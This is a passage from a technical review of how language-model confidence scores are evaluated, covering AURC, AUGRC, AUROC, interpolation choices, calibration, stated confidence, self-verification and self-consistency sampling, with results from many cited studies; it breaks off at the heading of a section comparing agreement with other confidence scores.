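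The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the generalised risk averaged over all coverages. A mistake at position t adds the same amount at every coverage from t to 1, so its weight is 1 − t. A mistake at the top therefore counts twice as much as one in the middle, whereas in AURC a mistake at the edge of the top 1% counts nearly seven times as much as one in the middle. The plain average of the generalised risk over the n coverages equals SELE, the stand-in for AURC used in training.

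For answers that are either right or wrong, Traub and colleagues derive a formula that links the AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

A lower AUGRC is better, and the value always lies between 0 and ½. Random scores give ½(1 − a). If two answers are drawn at random, the chance that the higher-scoring one is wrong is twice the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues give this interpretation without the factor of two. Both rankings in the AUROC table have an AUGRC of 0.115, since they have the same accuracy and the same AUROC.

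Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should depend on both accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- It should improve when either of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should measure the quality of a ranking by how many swaps separate it from the best order.
- It should work with any kind of confidence score.
- It should work with other measures of error besides right and wrong.

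They find that AURC fails the second and third requirements. We can see the second failure by comparing the ranking with errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10 to that of a second model with errors at ranks 4, 5, 7 and 8. The second model has lower accuracy (0.6 against 0.7) and lower AUROC (0.583 against 0.667), but higher AUC (0.724 against 0.676). AUGRC, where lower is better, puts the two models in the expected order, with 0.180 for the second and 0.115 for the first.

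This argument is weakened by its third requirement, which nearly assumes the conclusion. The AUROC itself counts swaps, and any measure that puts extra weight on the top of the ranking will fail the requirement. Someone who thinks a model's most confident answers deserve special scrutiny has no reason to accept it. The AUGRC also suits that person poorly, because at 10% coverage the generalised risk cannot exceed 0.10 even if every answer the model gives is wrong.

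Generalised risk and selective risk are useful to different people. A hospital that counts misdiagnoses per thousand patients admitted is measuring generalised risk. A patient who has received an answer from the model needs the selective risk to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. Traub and colleagues accept this use of selective risk at a single threshold and object only to averaging it over thresholds. But the average is also useful when nobody knows which coverage the user will choose.

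The choice of measure affects which methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 kinds of confidence score on six image datasets, first by AURC and then by AUGRC, and the top three differed on five of the six. Both rankings were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so the differences came from the measures and not from the choice of test images. The experiment doesn't show which ranking is right.

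The case that Traub and colleagues examine most closely uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. One method had higher accuracy and AUROC, but the other had the better AURC. The first method made 446 mistakes, and a handful of very confident ones were enough to reverse the order on AURC. Traub and colleagues found that the pictures behind both methods' most confident mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Language model tests can have the same problem. If the answer key is wrong on a question that the model answers correctly and confidently, the answer counts as an error near the top of the confidence ranking, where it lowers the AUC most.

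### Rejection-accuracy curves and sparse scores

Some papers plot accuracy against the share of questions the model rejects instead of the share it answers. Since one share is 1 minus the other, the curve is the selective accuracy curve reversed left to right, and the area under it is the same. Traub and colleagues treat this area as directly equivalent to AURC. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an area under a rejection-accuracy curve for scores meant to detect confabulations, which the paper defines as arbitrary and incorrect answers. That area equals the AUC if the curve covers every rejected share from 0 to 1 and the calculation handles ties in the same way.

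The second condition matters a good deal in practice. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, studied sparse scores, which take only a few distinct values. When they asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence, it used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. This leaves users few thresholds to choose from. On this dataset, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Anyone who needed 98% had to move to the next threshold and reject 39.7%.

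Sparse scores also leave wide gaps between the measured points of the curve, and software fills these gaps in different ways. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold that a user could set. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines. By convention, the accuracy is 1 when the model rejects everything, so the last line ends at 1. If a model has an accuracy of 0.7 and gives every answer the same confidence, linear interpolation therefore gives an area of 0.85, even though the scores contain no information. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.70, and splitting ties at random gives the same value on average.

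Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence methods for Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets and found that the choice between linear and stepwise interpolation can greatly change their ranking. The method that scores an answer by how often it recurs in four samples came first with linear interpolation, with an average area of 0.808, but last with stepwise interpolation, with 0.683. Four samples allow at most four levels of agreement, so large groups of answers share the top score, and linear interpolation adds a lot of area by drawing a straight line from there to perfect accuracy. The probability of the label token, which rarely produces ties, scored 0.723 with both, which placed it last under linear interpolation and third under stepwise. They recommend stepwise interpolation for all such comparisons. They also inspected the public code of several papers and found that linear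 interpolation is common, so published areas for text-only confidence methods may be too high.

### Calibration and averages over subjects

The AUC and the AUROC use only the order of the scores, so neither measures calibration. A method can therefore improve the ranking while damaging calibration. When Shrivastava and colleagues replaced GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's token probabilities, the average AUC improved, but the average ECE got worse, from 0.164 to 0.242.

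Calibration measured by itself can be just as misleading. Merdjanovska and colleagues used random numbers as a baseline, and only one of the other methods they tested had a lower ECE than the random numbers' average of 0.223. Asking the model directly for its confidence gave a slightly worse ECE of 0.235, but its AUROC was 0.661, compared with 0.482 for the random numbers. Cattelan and Silva found a similar conflict in image classifiers. The method that gave the best calibration improved the normalised AURC only slightly. Among the methods that produce probabilities, the one that improved the normalised AURC most did little for calibration and sometimes made it worse.

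The Brier score depends on both separation and calibration. It is the average squared difference between each confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In the ten-question example from the first section, the original scores have a Brier score of 0.165. It rises to 0.210 if every score is replaced with 0.7, which loses the separation, and to 0.285 if the scores are halved, which loses the calibration. Traub and colleagues reject the Brier score for selective classification because calibration affects it, though this is an advantage for a user who will read the scores as probabilities. The Brier score also cannot handle scores that are not probabilities.

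Calibration also determines whether a threshold chosen on one kind of question works on another. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.104 on TruthfulQA and 0.420 on abstract algebra. A threshold that lets through few mistakes on the first set may let through many on the second. Separate AUCs for the two sets would not show this, because each depends only on how confidence ranks the answers within its own set.

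Averages can hide such differences between subjects. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write two solutions to each problem, pick the better one and state their confidence in the choice. A choice counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of three other language models. Over 17,420 choices, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct choices than for incorrect ones, but it was lower in 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset.

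Woo and colleagues then counted the subject categories in which a model was both accurate and well calibrated, averaging the count over a range of standards for accuracy and calibration. JiuZhang3.0-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, had the best overall ECE, 0.199, but scored only 0.019 on this stricter test. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a worse ECE, 0.260, but scored 0.209. They examined the ECE and the Brier score but not the AUC. However, an average AUC can hide the same kind of failure. GPT-4's average of 0.805 over twelve sets includes the physics questions, on which its confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

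## Asking the model for a number

Direct confidence means asking the model once for both an answer and a score. In their 2023 experiments, Shrivastava and colleagues prompted the model to pick one of the valid options and give a number between 0 and 1, where higher numbers mean more confidence.

Two made-up examples follow the instruction, and they only show the model what format to use. Each has placeholder text instead of a question, five placeholder options, an answer and a confidence score. The first example gives (D) with 0.4, and the second gives (A) with 0.7. The real question comes last, and the model continues with a letter and then a number, so its own answer is already in the text when it generates the score. It runs at temperature 0, which means it picks the most probable token at every step.

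The wording of the prompt made little difference. Shrivastava and colleagues tried 24 variants, including scales from 0 to 100, phrases such as "very sure", and a separate follow-up question about confidence. One variant asked the model to reason about its confidence first, but early tests indicated that this made overconfidence worse, because the model often justified wrong answers. Changing the answers and numbers in the made-up examples also had little effect. They chose the prompt that came closest, across all the models, to each model's best AUC. They made this choice using the same twelve question sets on which they report results, which makes direct confidence look slightly better than it is.

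The table gives the 2023 averages over those sets. Token probabilities were available only for Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC, stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUC, own token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 57.1% | 57.7% | 0.504 | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 59.0% | 0.515 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.8% | 62.4% | 0.548 | 73.1% |
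| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5% | 73.5% | 0.644 | – |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 80.5% | 0.650 | – |

GPT-3.5's stated confidence was almost useless, achieving about 3% of the possible gain over random ranking. Claude-v1.3 and GPT-4 each achieved about a third of that possible gain. Stated confidence was better in the stronger models, but GPT-4's AUROC was still below the 0.717 achieved with text-davinci-003's token probabilities.

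### Coarse scores

The main fault of stated confidence is that it takes so few values. Across all twelve question sets, which total at most 3,000 questions, GPT-4 used eight different numbers, while Llama 2 70B's token probabilities took 1,456 different values. GPT-4 gave half the questions a confidence of 0.9, so at least a quarter of all pairs of questions had tied scores. Text-davinci-003 was worse. On at least seven of the sets, its AUROC was exactly 0.500 and its AUC equalled its accuracy to three decimal places, as would happen if every question had the same score.

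Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that models repeat round numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. Telling GPT-4 that it was fine to be less sure did not raise the AUC, because its accuracy fell.

Stated confidence also changes with cues unrelated to whether the answer is right. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, prompted three models to answer as an expert or as a layman. Stated confidence was higher in the expert role and lower in the layman role, although accuracy was similar.

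### Breaking ties with another model

To break GPT-4's ties with Llama 2's token probabilities, Shrivastava and colleagues took a weighted average of the two scores for each question:

score = (1 − α) · GPT-4's stated confidence + α · Llama 2's probability

With α = 0.001, Llama 2 adds at most 0.001 to the score, which is too little to reorder answers that GPT-4 gave different round numbers. Suppose GPT-4 gives two answers a confidence of 0.9, and Llama 2 gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Their scores become 0.8999 and 0.8995. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 scores at most 0.8002, below both.

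This 0.1% share raised GPT-4's AUC to 83.0% and its AUROC from 0.650 to 0.692. The best weight, 0.4, gave an AUC of 83.4%, slightly above the 82.8% from sampling GPT-4 five times per question. Tie-breaking needs no tuning, but Shrivastava and colleagues picked the 0.4 weight for its average over the same question sets, so part of its 0.4-point gain over the 0.1% share may come from that choice.

Even with the ties broken, GPT-4 achieved less than half of the possible gain over random ranking. Some of the remaining shortfall must come from the order of its stated scores or from the limits of Llama 2's probabilities as a tie-breaker. For GPT-3.5, tie-breaking raised the AUC from 59.0% to 71.9%, the same as Llama 2's probabilities alone, so GPT-3.5's own scores seem to have added nothing.

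A second model is most useful if it tends to get the same questions right as the first. GPT-4's right answers had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's and 0.19 with those of the smaller Llama 2 13B. When mixed with GPT-4's scores, the 13B model's scores gave about two-thirds of the gain that the 70B model's did. The second model does not have to provide token probabilities. Mixing in Claude-v1.3's stated confidence raised GPT-4's AUC by 2.1 points, probably because the two models' round numbers fell on different questions.

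### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Newer models show a similar gap between the numbers they write and the probabilities they compute. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in seven models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The models stated a probability for each option. The option with the highest token probability counted as the answer, and both kinds of confidence were measured for that option. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on three of the six question sets.

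| | MMBench | MMStar | ConBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, token probability | 0.913 | 0.740 | 0.905 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.697 | 0.590 | 0.777 |
| ECE, token probability | 0.076 | 0.284 | 0.123 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.060 | 0.217 | 0.084 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities on all three sets, but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities had the higher AUROC for all seven models on these sets. But on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many professional subjects, stated confidence had the higher AUROC for at least four of the five open models. For InternVL2.5-4B, the AUROC was 0.777 with stated confidence and 0.316 with token probabilities, so the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong answers.

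Dang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of confidence in a formula fitted to labelled questions. On MMBench, this cut GPT-4o's ECE to 0.019, but the AUROC was 0.908, slightly below that of token probabilities alone. The combination is therefore more useful for reading the scores as probabilities than for ranking answers.

### Asking the model to check its answer

Another approach, self-verification, is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open models with multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA. Each model first picked the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. Phalod then used a second prompt to ask the model whether that answer was True or False. The confidence score was the probability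 of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so this version needs access to token probabilities.

Making an extra request for a number is worthwhile only if that number does better than the scores available from the first request. Phalod compared it with two such scores, one based on the average log-probability of each option and the other on the total, which isn't adjusted for length. The table shows some of his AURC results converted to AUC.

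| Model and question set | Accuracy | AUC, average log-probability | AUC, self-verification | AUC, total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 0.636 | 0.857 | 0.846 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 53.4% | 0.573 | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 52.9% | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.734 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 26.5% | 0.309 | 0.193 | 0.218 |

The accuracy column applies to the average log-probability and self-verification, which score the same answers. Using the total log-probability changes some of the answers as well as the scores. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification gave Qwen-7B a much higher AUROC than the total did (0.886 against 0.753), but the AUCs were almost equal because the total picked correct answers more often. Phalod did not apply self-verification to the answers picked by the total, which might have combined the higher AUROC with the higher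 accuracy.

Self-verification did worse on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's AUC fell below its accuracy, and its AUROC was 0.363, so it tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning but miss a false answer that is fluent. That would fit a test built around popular misconceptions, though the two question sets also differ in other ways. The wording of the check also mattered more on TruthfulQA, where Qwen-1.5B's AUROC was 0.620 with one prompt and 0.548 with another.

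### Comparing the answer with its alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) argue in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that models are suggestible, meaning that seeing a claim in the prompt can raise a model's confidence in that claim when it knows little about the subject. For example, a model may give 60% to the claim that a little-known person was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990.

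Their method has the model generate plausible wrong answers, called distractors, and rate each one in a separate request. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the answer and cᵢ is the confidence in distractor i. The weight wᵢ comes from a small language model that predicts whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The weight is low if the distractor repeats another distractor or is compatible with the answer. In the birth-year example, the total is 1.2 and the confidence drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

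Normalising can change the ranking because the total differs between questions. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with a confidence of 0.9. If it gives almost no confidence to the distractors for the first question, that answer stays at 0.9. If it gives confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 to two distractors for the second question, and both count at full weight, that answer drops to 0.9/2.4, or 0.375. The method can therefore break ties without a second model's confidence scores.

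The method worked well when confidence was the probability the model assigned to the token that marks an answer as correct. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, AUROC (which the paper labels "AUC") rose from 0.817 to 0.853. The full method, which also uses agreement among five sampled answers, left 0.2% of question pairs tied, compared with 33% for the original scores.

The gains were less consistent when the models stated their confidence in text. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared normalised scores with those from a prompt that asks for several guesses and their probabilities at once. Normalising lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.632 to 0.607 and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.566 to 0.595. ECE improved from 0.338 to 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.535 to 0.208 for Gemini. For text-only scores,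 there is good evidence that the method reduces overconfidence but little evidence that it improves the AUC.

### Estimating confidence without answering

Xu and colleagues asked the model for its confidence separately from its answers. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, one prompt shows the model ten questions and asks how many it could answer correctly, and a separate prompt asks for the answers. They tested this on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level.

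| Model | One question, answer and confidence | Ten questions, answers and estimate | Ten questions, estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because both use groups of ten questions. Separating the estimate from the answers lowered ECE for all three models. These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results. The paper's own column of averages appears to swap Claude-3 and GPT-4o, so the 58.4% reduction from the ordinary prompt that it reports for GPT-4o belongs to Claude-3, and GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

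Much of the improvement came from lower confidence estimates, which helped on hard questions but could worsen calibration on easy ones. Llama-3-70B answered 90% of the college biology questions correctly, and its ECE on them rose from 0.014 with the ordinary prompt to 0.171.

Answer-free confidence, as Xu and colleagues tested it, cannot rank individual questions because all ten questions in a group share one estimate. Asking about one question at a time would allow a ranking, but the score would still not depend on which answer the model then gave. Confidence scores that come from another model have the same limitation.

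### Recent models

Results from 2026 vary more between tasks than between models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested the stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one set of results, AUROC ranged from 0.785 to 0.851, and stated confidence did better than ten-sample self-consistency for three of the four models. In two other sets, AUROC was between 0.617 and 0.748.

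*When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.638 for GPT-5 mini, 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on mathematics problems. These are close to GPT-4's average of 0.650 in 2023. The questions are different, so this does not show a lack of progress, but a newer model's stated confidence still needs testing on the task at hand.

More reasoning may improve a model's stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found a Brier score of 0.141 for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Larger models also scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, with 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Differences in accuracy can explain part of such a gap. A model that always states a confidence of 1 has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so Brier scores alone do not show that the larger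 models rank their answers better.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can improve confidence scores considerably. The method proposed in *When Words Fall Short* combines written reasoning with a model's internal features and reached an AUROC of 0.878 on the mathematics problems. However, it was trained on problems from one of the three collections in the test, and the commercial models were not.

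In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state better confidence scores. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of a set of trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached 0.805 on the same questions, so the activations contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

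To make training examples, Cacioli sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and used an answer key to count how many were right. The count set the target confidence, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, together with the target confidence.

Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the questions where the most common answer was right. It failed, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Almost all the remaining targets were high, so the model had hardly any examples of low confidence to learn from. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501, so learning the format alone does not explain the gain.

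The AUC rose from 0.623 to 0.691 even though accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. A user who lets the model abstain may benefit, but one who needs every question answered loses 7.5 points of accuracy. Training on wrong answers is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because accuracy fell just as far in the version that left those questions out. Cacioli presents the successful run as exploratory, and it covers only one small model.

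The trained model's scores were also coarser than GPT-4's had been in 2023. The model gave 494 of the 1,000 test answers a confidence of 5% and 498 a confidence of 95%. About 77% of the answers scored at 95% were right, compared with 22% of those scored at 5%, but a user choosing among answers with the same score would have to do so at random.

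## Sampling many answers and measuring agreement

A model asked for its confidence tends to repeat a few round numbers. Self-consistency instead scores confidence by how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling. Like direct confidence, it needs only the text of the replies.

### From better answers to confidence scores

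Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, worked with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The usual practice was to generate one chain of reasoning, taking the most probable token at each step. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question and kept the final answer that occurred most often:

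answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer in sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that a problem often has several correct solutions that all end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to end in different ones. The majority vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

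Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the sampled text, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K. This was no better than counting every vote equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its samples for a question. Agreement between samples therefore provided information missing from their individual probabilities.

When a model is sampled several times on the same question, the share of samples that give the most common answer can serve as a confidence score. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested this on GPT-3.5 with three ways of getting varied samples: repeating the same prompt, rewording the question, and adding misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be ...". The third method assumes that misleading hints will not change a confident answer. The table compares the AUROC of these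 methods with that of stated confidence, which needs only one request.

| Method | Requests | GSM8K | Professional law | StrategyQA | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 1 | 0.548 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence in several guesses | 1 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.613 | 0.652 |
| Agreement, same prompt | 5 | 0.927 | 0.656 | 0.608 | 0.730 |
| Agreement, reworded questions | 5 | 0.744 | 0.608 | 0.613 | 0.692 |
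| Agreement, misleading hints | 5 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.615 | 0.696 |

Repeating the same prompt worked best on average, but most of its lead comes from GSM8K, the mathematics dataset. On the other four datasets, its average AUC was 0.681, compared with 0.669 for a single prompt that asked for several guesses and their probabilities. Agreement is a better sign of correctness in mathematics, where a problem has many possible wrong answers and mistakes rarely coincide, than on StrategyQA, where each yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

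### Rules for combining the samples

Xiong and colleagues describe three ways to turn the samples into a score. The simplest is plain agreement, the share of the M samples that give answer Y:

agreement = (1/M) · Σᵢ 1(Yᵢ = Y)

The second rule also uses the confidence Cᵢ that the model states with each sample. It divides the confidence behind answer Y by the confidence behind all the answers:

weighted agreement = Σᵢ 1(Yᵢ = Y) · Cᵢ / Σᵢ Cᵢ

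Suppose four samples give B, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and one gives C with 0.9. Plain agreement for B is 4/5, or 0.80. The confidences for B sum to 3.2 and all five sum to 4.1, so the weighted score is 3.2/4.1, or 0.78. It is slightly lower because the confidence for C is higher than the average confidence for B, which is 0.8.

The third rule, Pair-Rank, needs a prompt that asks for several guesses in order of preference. For each pair of candidate answers, it records which comes first in each sample. It then fits a probability P to every candidate so that answer u precedes answer v with probability P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)). If the only candidates are B and C, and B comes first in four of five samples, the best fit is 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. Pair-Rank is still a form of absolute confidence because it only compares answers to the same question.

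The weighted rule ignores stated confidence whenever all the samples agree. If all five samples give B with a confidence of 0.5, the numerator and denominator are both 2.5, so the score is 1. The score is also 1 if they all give B with a confidence of 0.9. Stated confidence therefore cannot separate the unanimous answers, which tie at the top of the ranking, where mistakes lower the AUC most.

A plain average avoids this. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combine the two kinds of confidence as follows:

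hybrid score = λ · agreement + (1 − λ) · average stated confidence for the majority answer

With λ = 0.5, the unanimous answer with a confidence of 0.5 gets a hybrid score of 0.75, and the one with a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.95. In the example with four votes for B, agreement and average confidence are both 0.80, so the hybrid score is also 0.80.

Xiong and colleagues compared their three rules on GPT-4 with five samples per question. The table gives the AUROC.

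| Question set | Agreement | Weighted agreement | Pair-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.844 | 0.410 | 0.803 |
| Professional law | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| Date understanding | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| Sports understanding | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| StrategyQA | 0.654 | 0.705 | 0.621 |
| Business ethics | 0.563 | 0.844 | 0.676 |
| **Mean** | **0.669** | **0.669** | **0.676** |

Xiong and colleagues recommend the weighted rule for separating right answers from wrong ones because it came first on five of the six sets. But its mean is no higher than plain agreement's, because on GSM8K it tended to score wrong answers above right ones. Pair-Rank has a clearer advantage in calibration, with a mean ECE of 0.069 against 0.120 for plain agreement.

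### Changes to the answer

Under each of these rules, the highest-scoring answer becomes the final answer. Self-consistency can therefore change which questions the model answers correctly, as well as how its answers are ranked. If the model's single reply to the question above had been C, direct confidence would have scored C, while self-consistency scores B.

The rules can also pick different answers. Suppose three samples give A with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two give D with 0.9 each. Plain agreement picks A with a score of 0.60. The weighted rule picks D with a score of 0.55, because D has 1.8 of the total confidence of 3.3.

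A higher AUC may then come entirely from better answers. Random scores have an expected AUC equal to the model's accuracy, so the majority vote on GSM8K would have raised PaLM-540B's expected AUC from 0.565 to 0.744 even if its confidence scores had been random. The effect should be much smaller when the model writes the letter of a multiple-choice answer without reasoning first. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable letter, which is usually also the majority choice over many samples. With only a few samples, the vote can pick a different letter by chance and lower accuracy.

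An experimenter can isolate the confidence scores by keeping the single reply as the answer and using the samples only to score it. This works with the plain agreement formula because Y can be any answer. Alternatively, the experimenter can report the accuracy of the new answers beside the AUC. Reporting that accuracy also matters for the 2025 comparison.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Shrivastava and colleagues tested hybrid self-consistency on GPT-4 in 2023, with five samples per question. They took the method from Xiong and colleagues and ran it on the same twelve question sets as direct confidence.

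| Method | AUC | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Hybrid self-consistency | 82.8% | 0.719 | 0.187 |
| Hybrid self-consistency mixed with Llama 2's token probabilities | 84.6% | 0.741 | 0.164 |

Hybrid self-consistency improved the AUC by 2.3 points and the AUROC by 0.069. The AUROC, which measures ranking, rose on all twelve sets. The AUC rose on ten, stayed the same on US foreign policy and fell slightly on professional law, from 0.732 to 0.729. On law, either the new answers were less accurate or more of the mistakes were near the top of the ranking. Shrivastava and colleagues list accuracies only for GPT-4's single answers, so readers cannot tell which happened, or how much of the average gain in AUC came from better answers.

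Calibration was worse on ten of the twelve sets. GPT-4's usual stated confidence of 0.9 was already too high, and the aggregation rules likely made this worse by giving unanimous answers a score at or near 1.

The last row of the table shows that adding Llama 2's probabilities to the five samples raised AUC by another 1.8 points, so the samples alone had not captured all the available information. These probabilities also cost far less than four extra requests to GPT-4.

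### Errors that repeat in every sample

As the number of samples grows, agreement on an answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, which can be far from the probability that the answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, five samples will all give that answer 77% of the time, and 50 samples will only give a more precise estimate of the 95%.

How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. When Cacioli sampled ten answers per question to make training examples for Gemma 3 4B, all ten were right on 48.2% of the questions and all ten were wrong on 36.5%. Measuring agreement could identify the all-wrong questions only where the wrong answers differed from each other. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency, but this score appears to count how many samples match the answer key, while a user without the key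 can only count how many match each other.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured repeated errors on a larger scale. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples for each of their assigned questions, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from the AIME mathematics competition. The table shows the GPQA results for three OpenAI models.

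| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Cases with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong answers among those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini with reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, had the highest agreement among its sampled answers, yet almost half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. On the same questions, gpt-4.1-mini was at least as accurate, and its agreement better predicted which answers were right. Ding suggests that training after the initial text prediction stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but does not test this explanation.

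Many of the errors did not depend on the wording of the prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked them. Some of those questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the model look worse than it is.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding asked 48 GPQA questions, each with the options in the original order and in two shuffled orders. gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1's for 56%. Both models picked option D about 15% of the time, whatever its content, although it should have been right about 25% of the time. Fifty samples with the options in one fixed order can agree because the model prefers certain positions. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this preference as disagreement.

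A smaller test with ten samples per question suggests that the problem extends beyond one company's models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at high agreement was 20%. Ding could not control the sampling temperature for these models and treats the comparison as exploratory.

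Asking a second model may not expose the error either. On the 14 questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model picked each wrong option. The estimate is rough with so few questions, but agreement between two companies' models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

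### Few values and high cost

As the Qwen3-32B results showed, agreement among a few samples takes few distinct values. With five samples, the majority answer to a yes-or-no question can score only 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so self-consistency can produce as many ties as stated confidence does.

Few samples also make the score noisy. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 80% of the time, five samples will all agree in about a third of cases, and the question will then tie with questions to which the model always gives the same answer. The standard deviation of the agreement score for this question is 0.18 with five samples and 0.06 with 50. Xiong and colleagues tried from 1 to 13 samples and found that the gains in AUROC and ECE became small as the number grew, while the computation required rose in proportion.

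The extra computation matters most for reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before each answer. Stopping once the answers clearly agree can reduce it. Ding simulated this on the stored samples and found that an average of 19.8 samples, 60% fewer, gave the same majority-vote error rate as 50. This shows that early stopping preserves the quality of the answers, but not that the confidence scores stay as good. Stopping early would leave more ties among the questions with high agreement.

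### Agreement against other confidence scores

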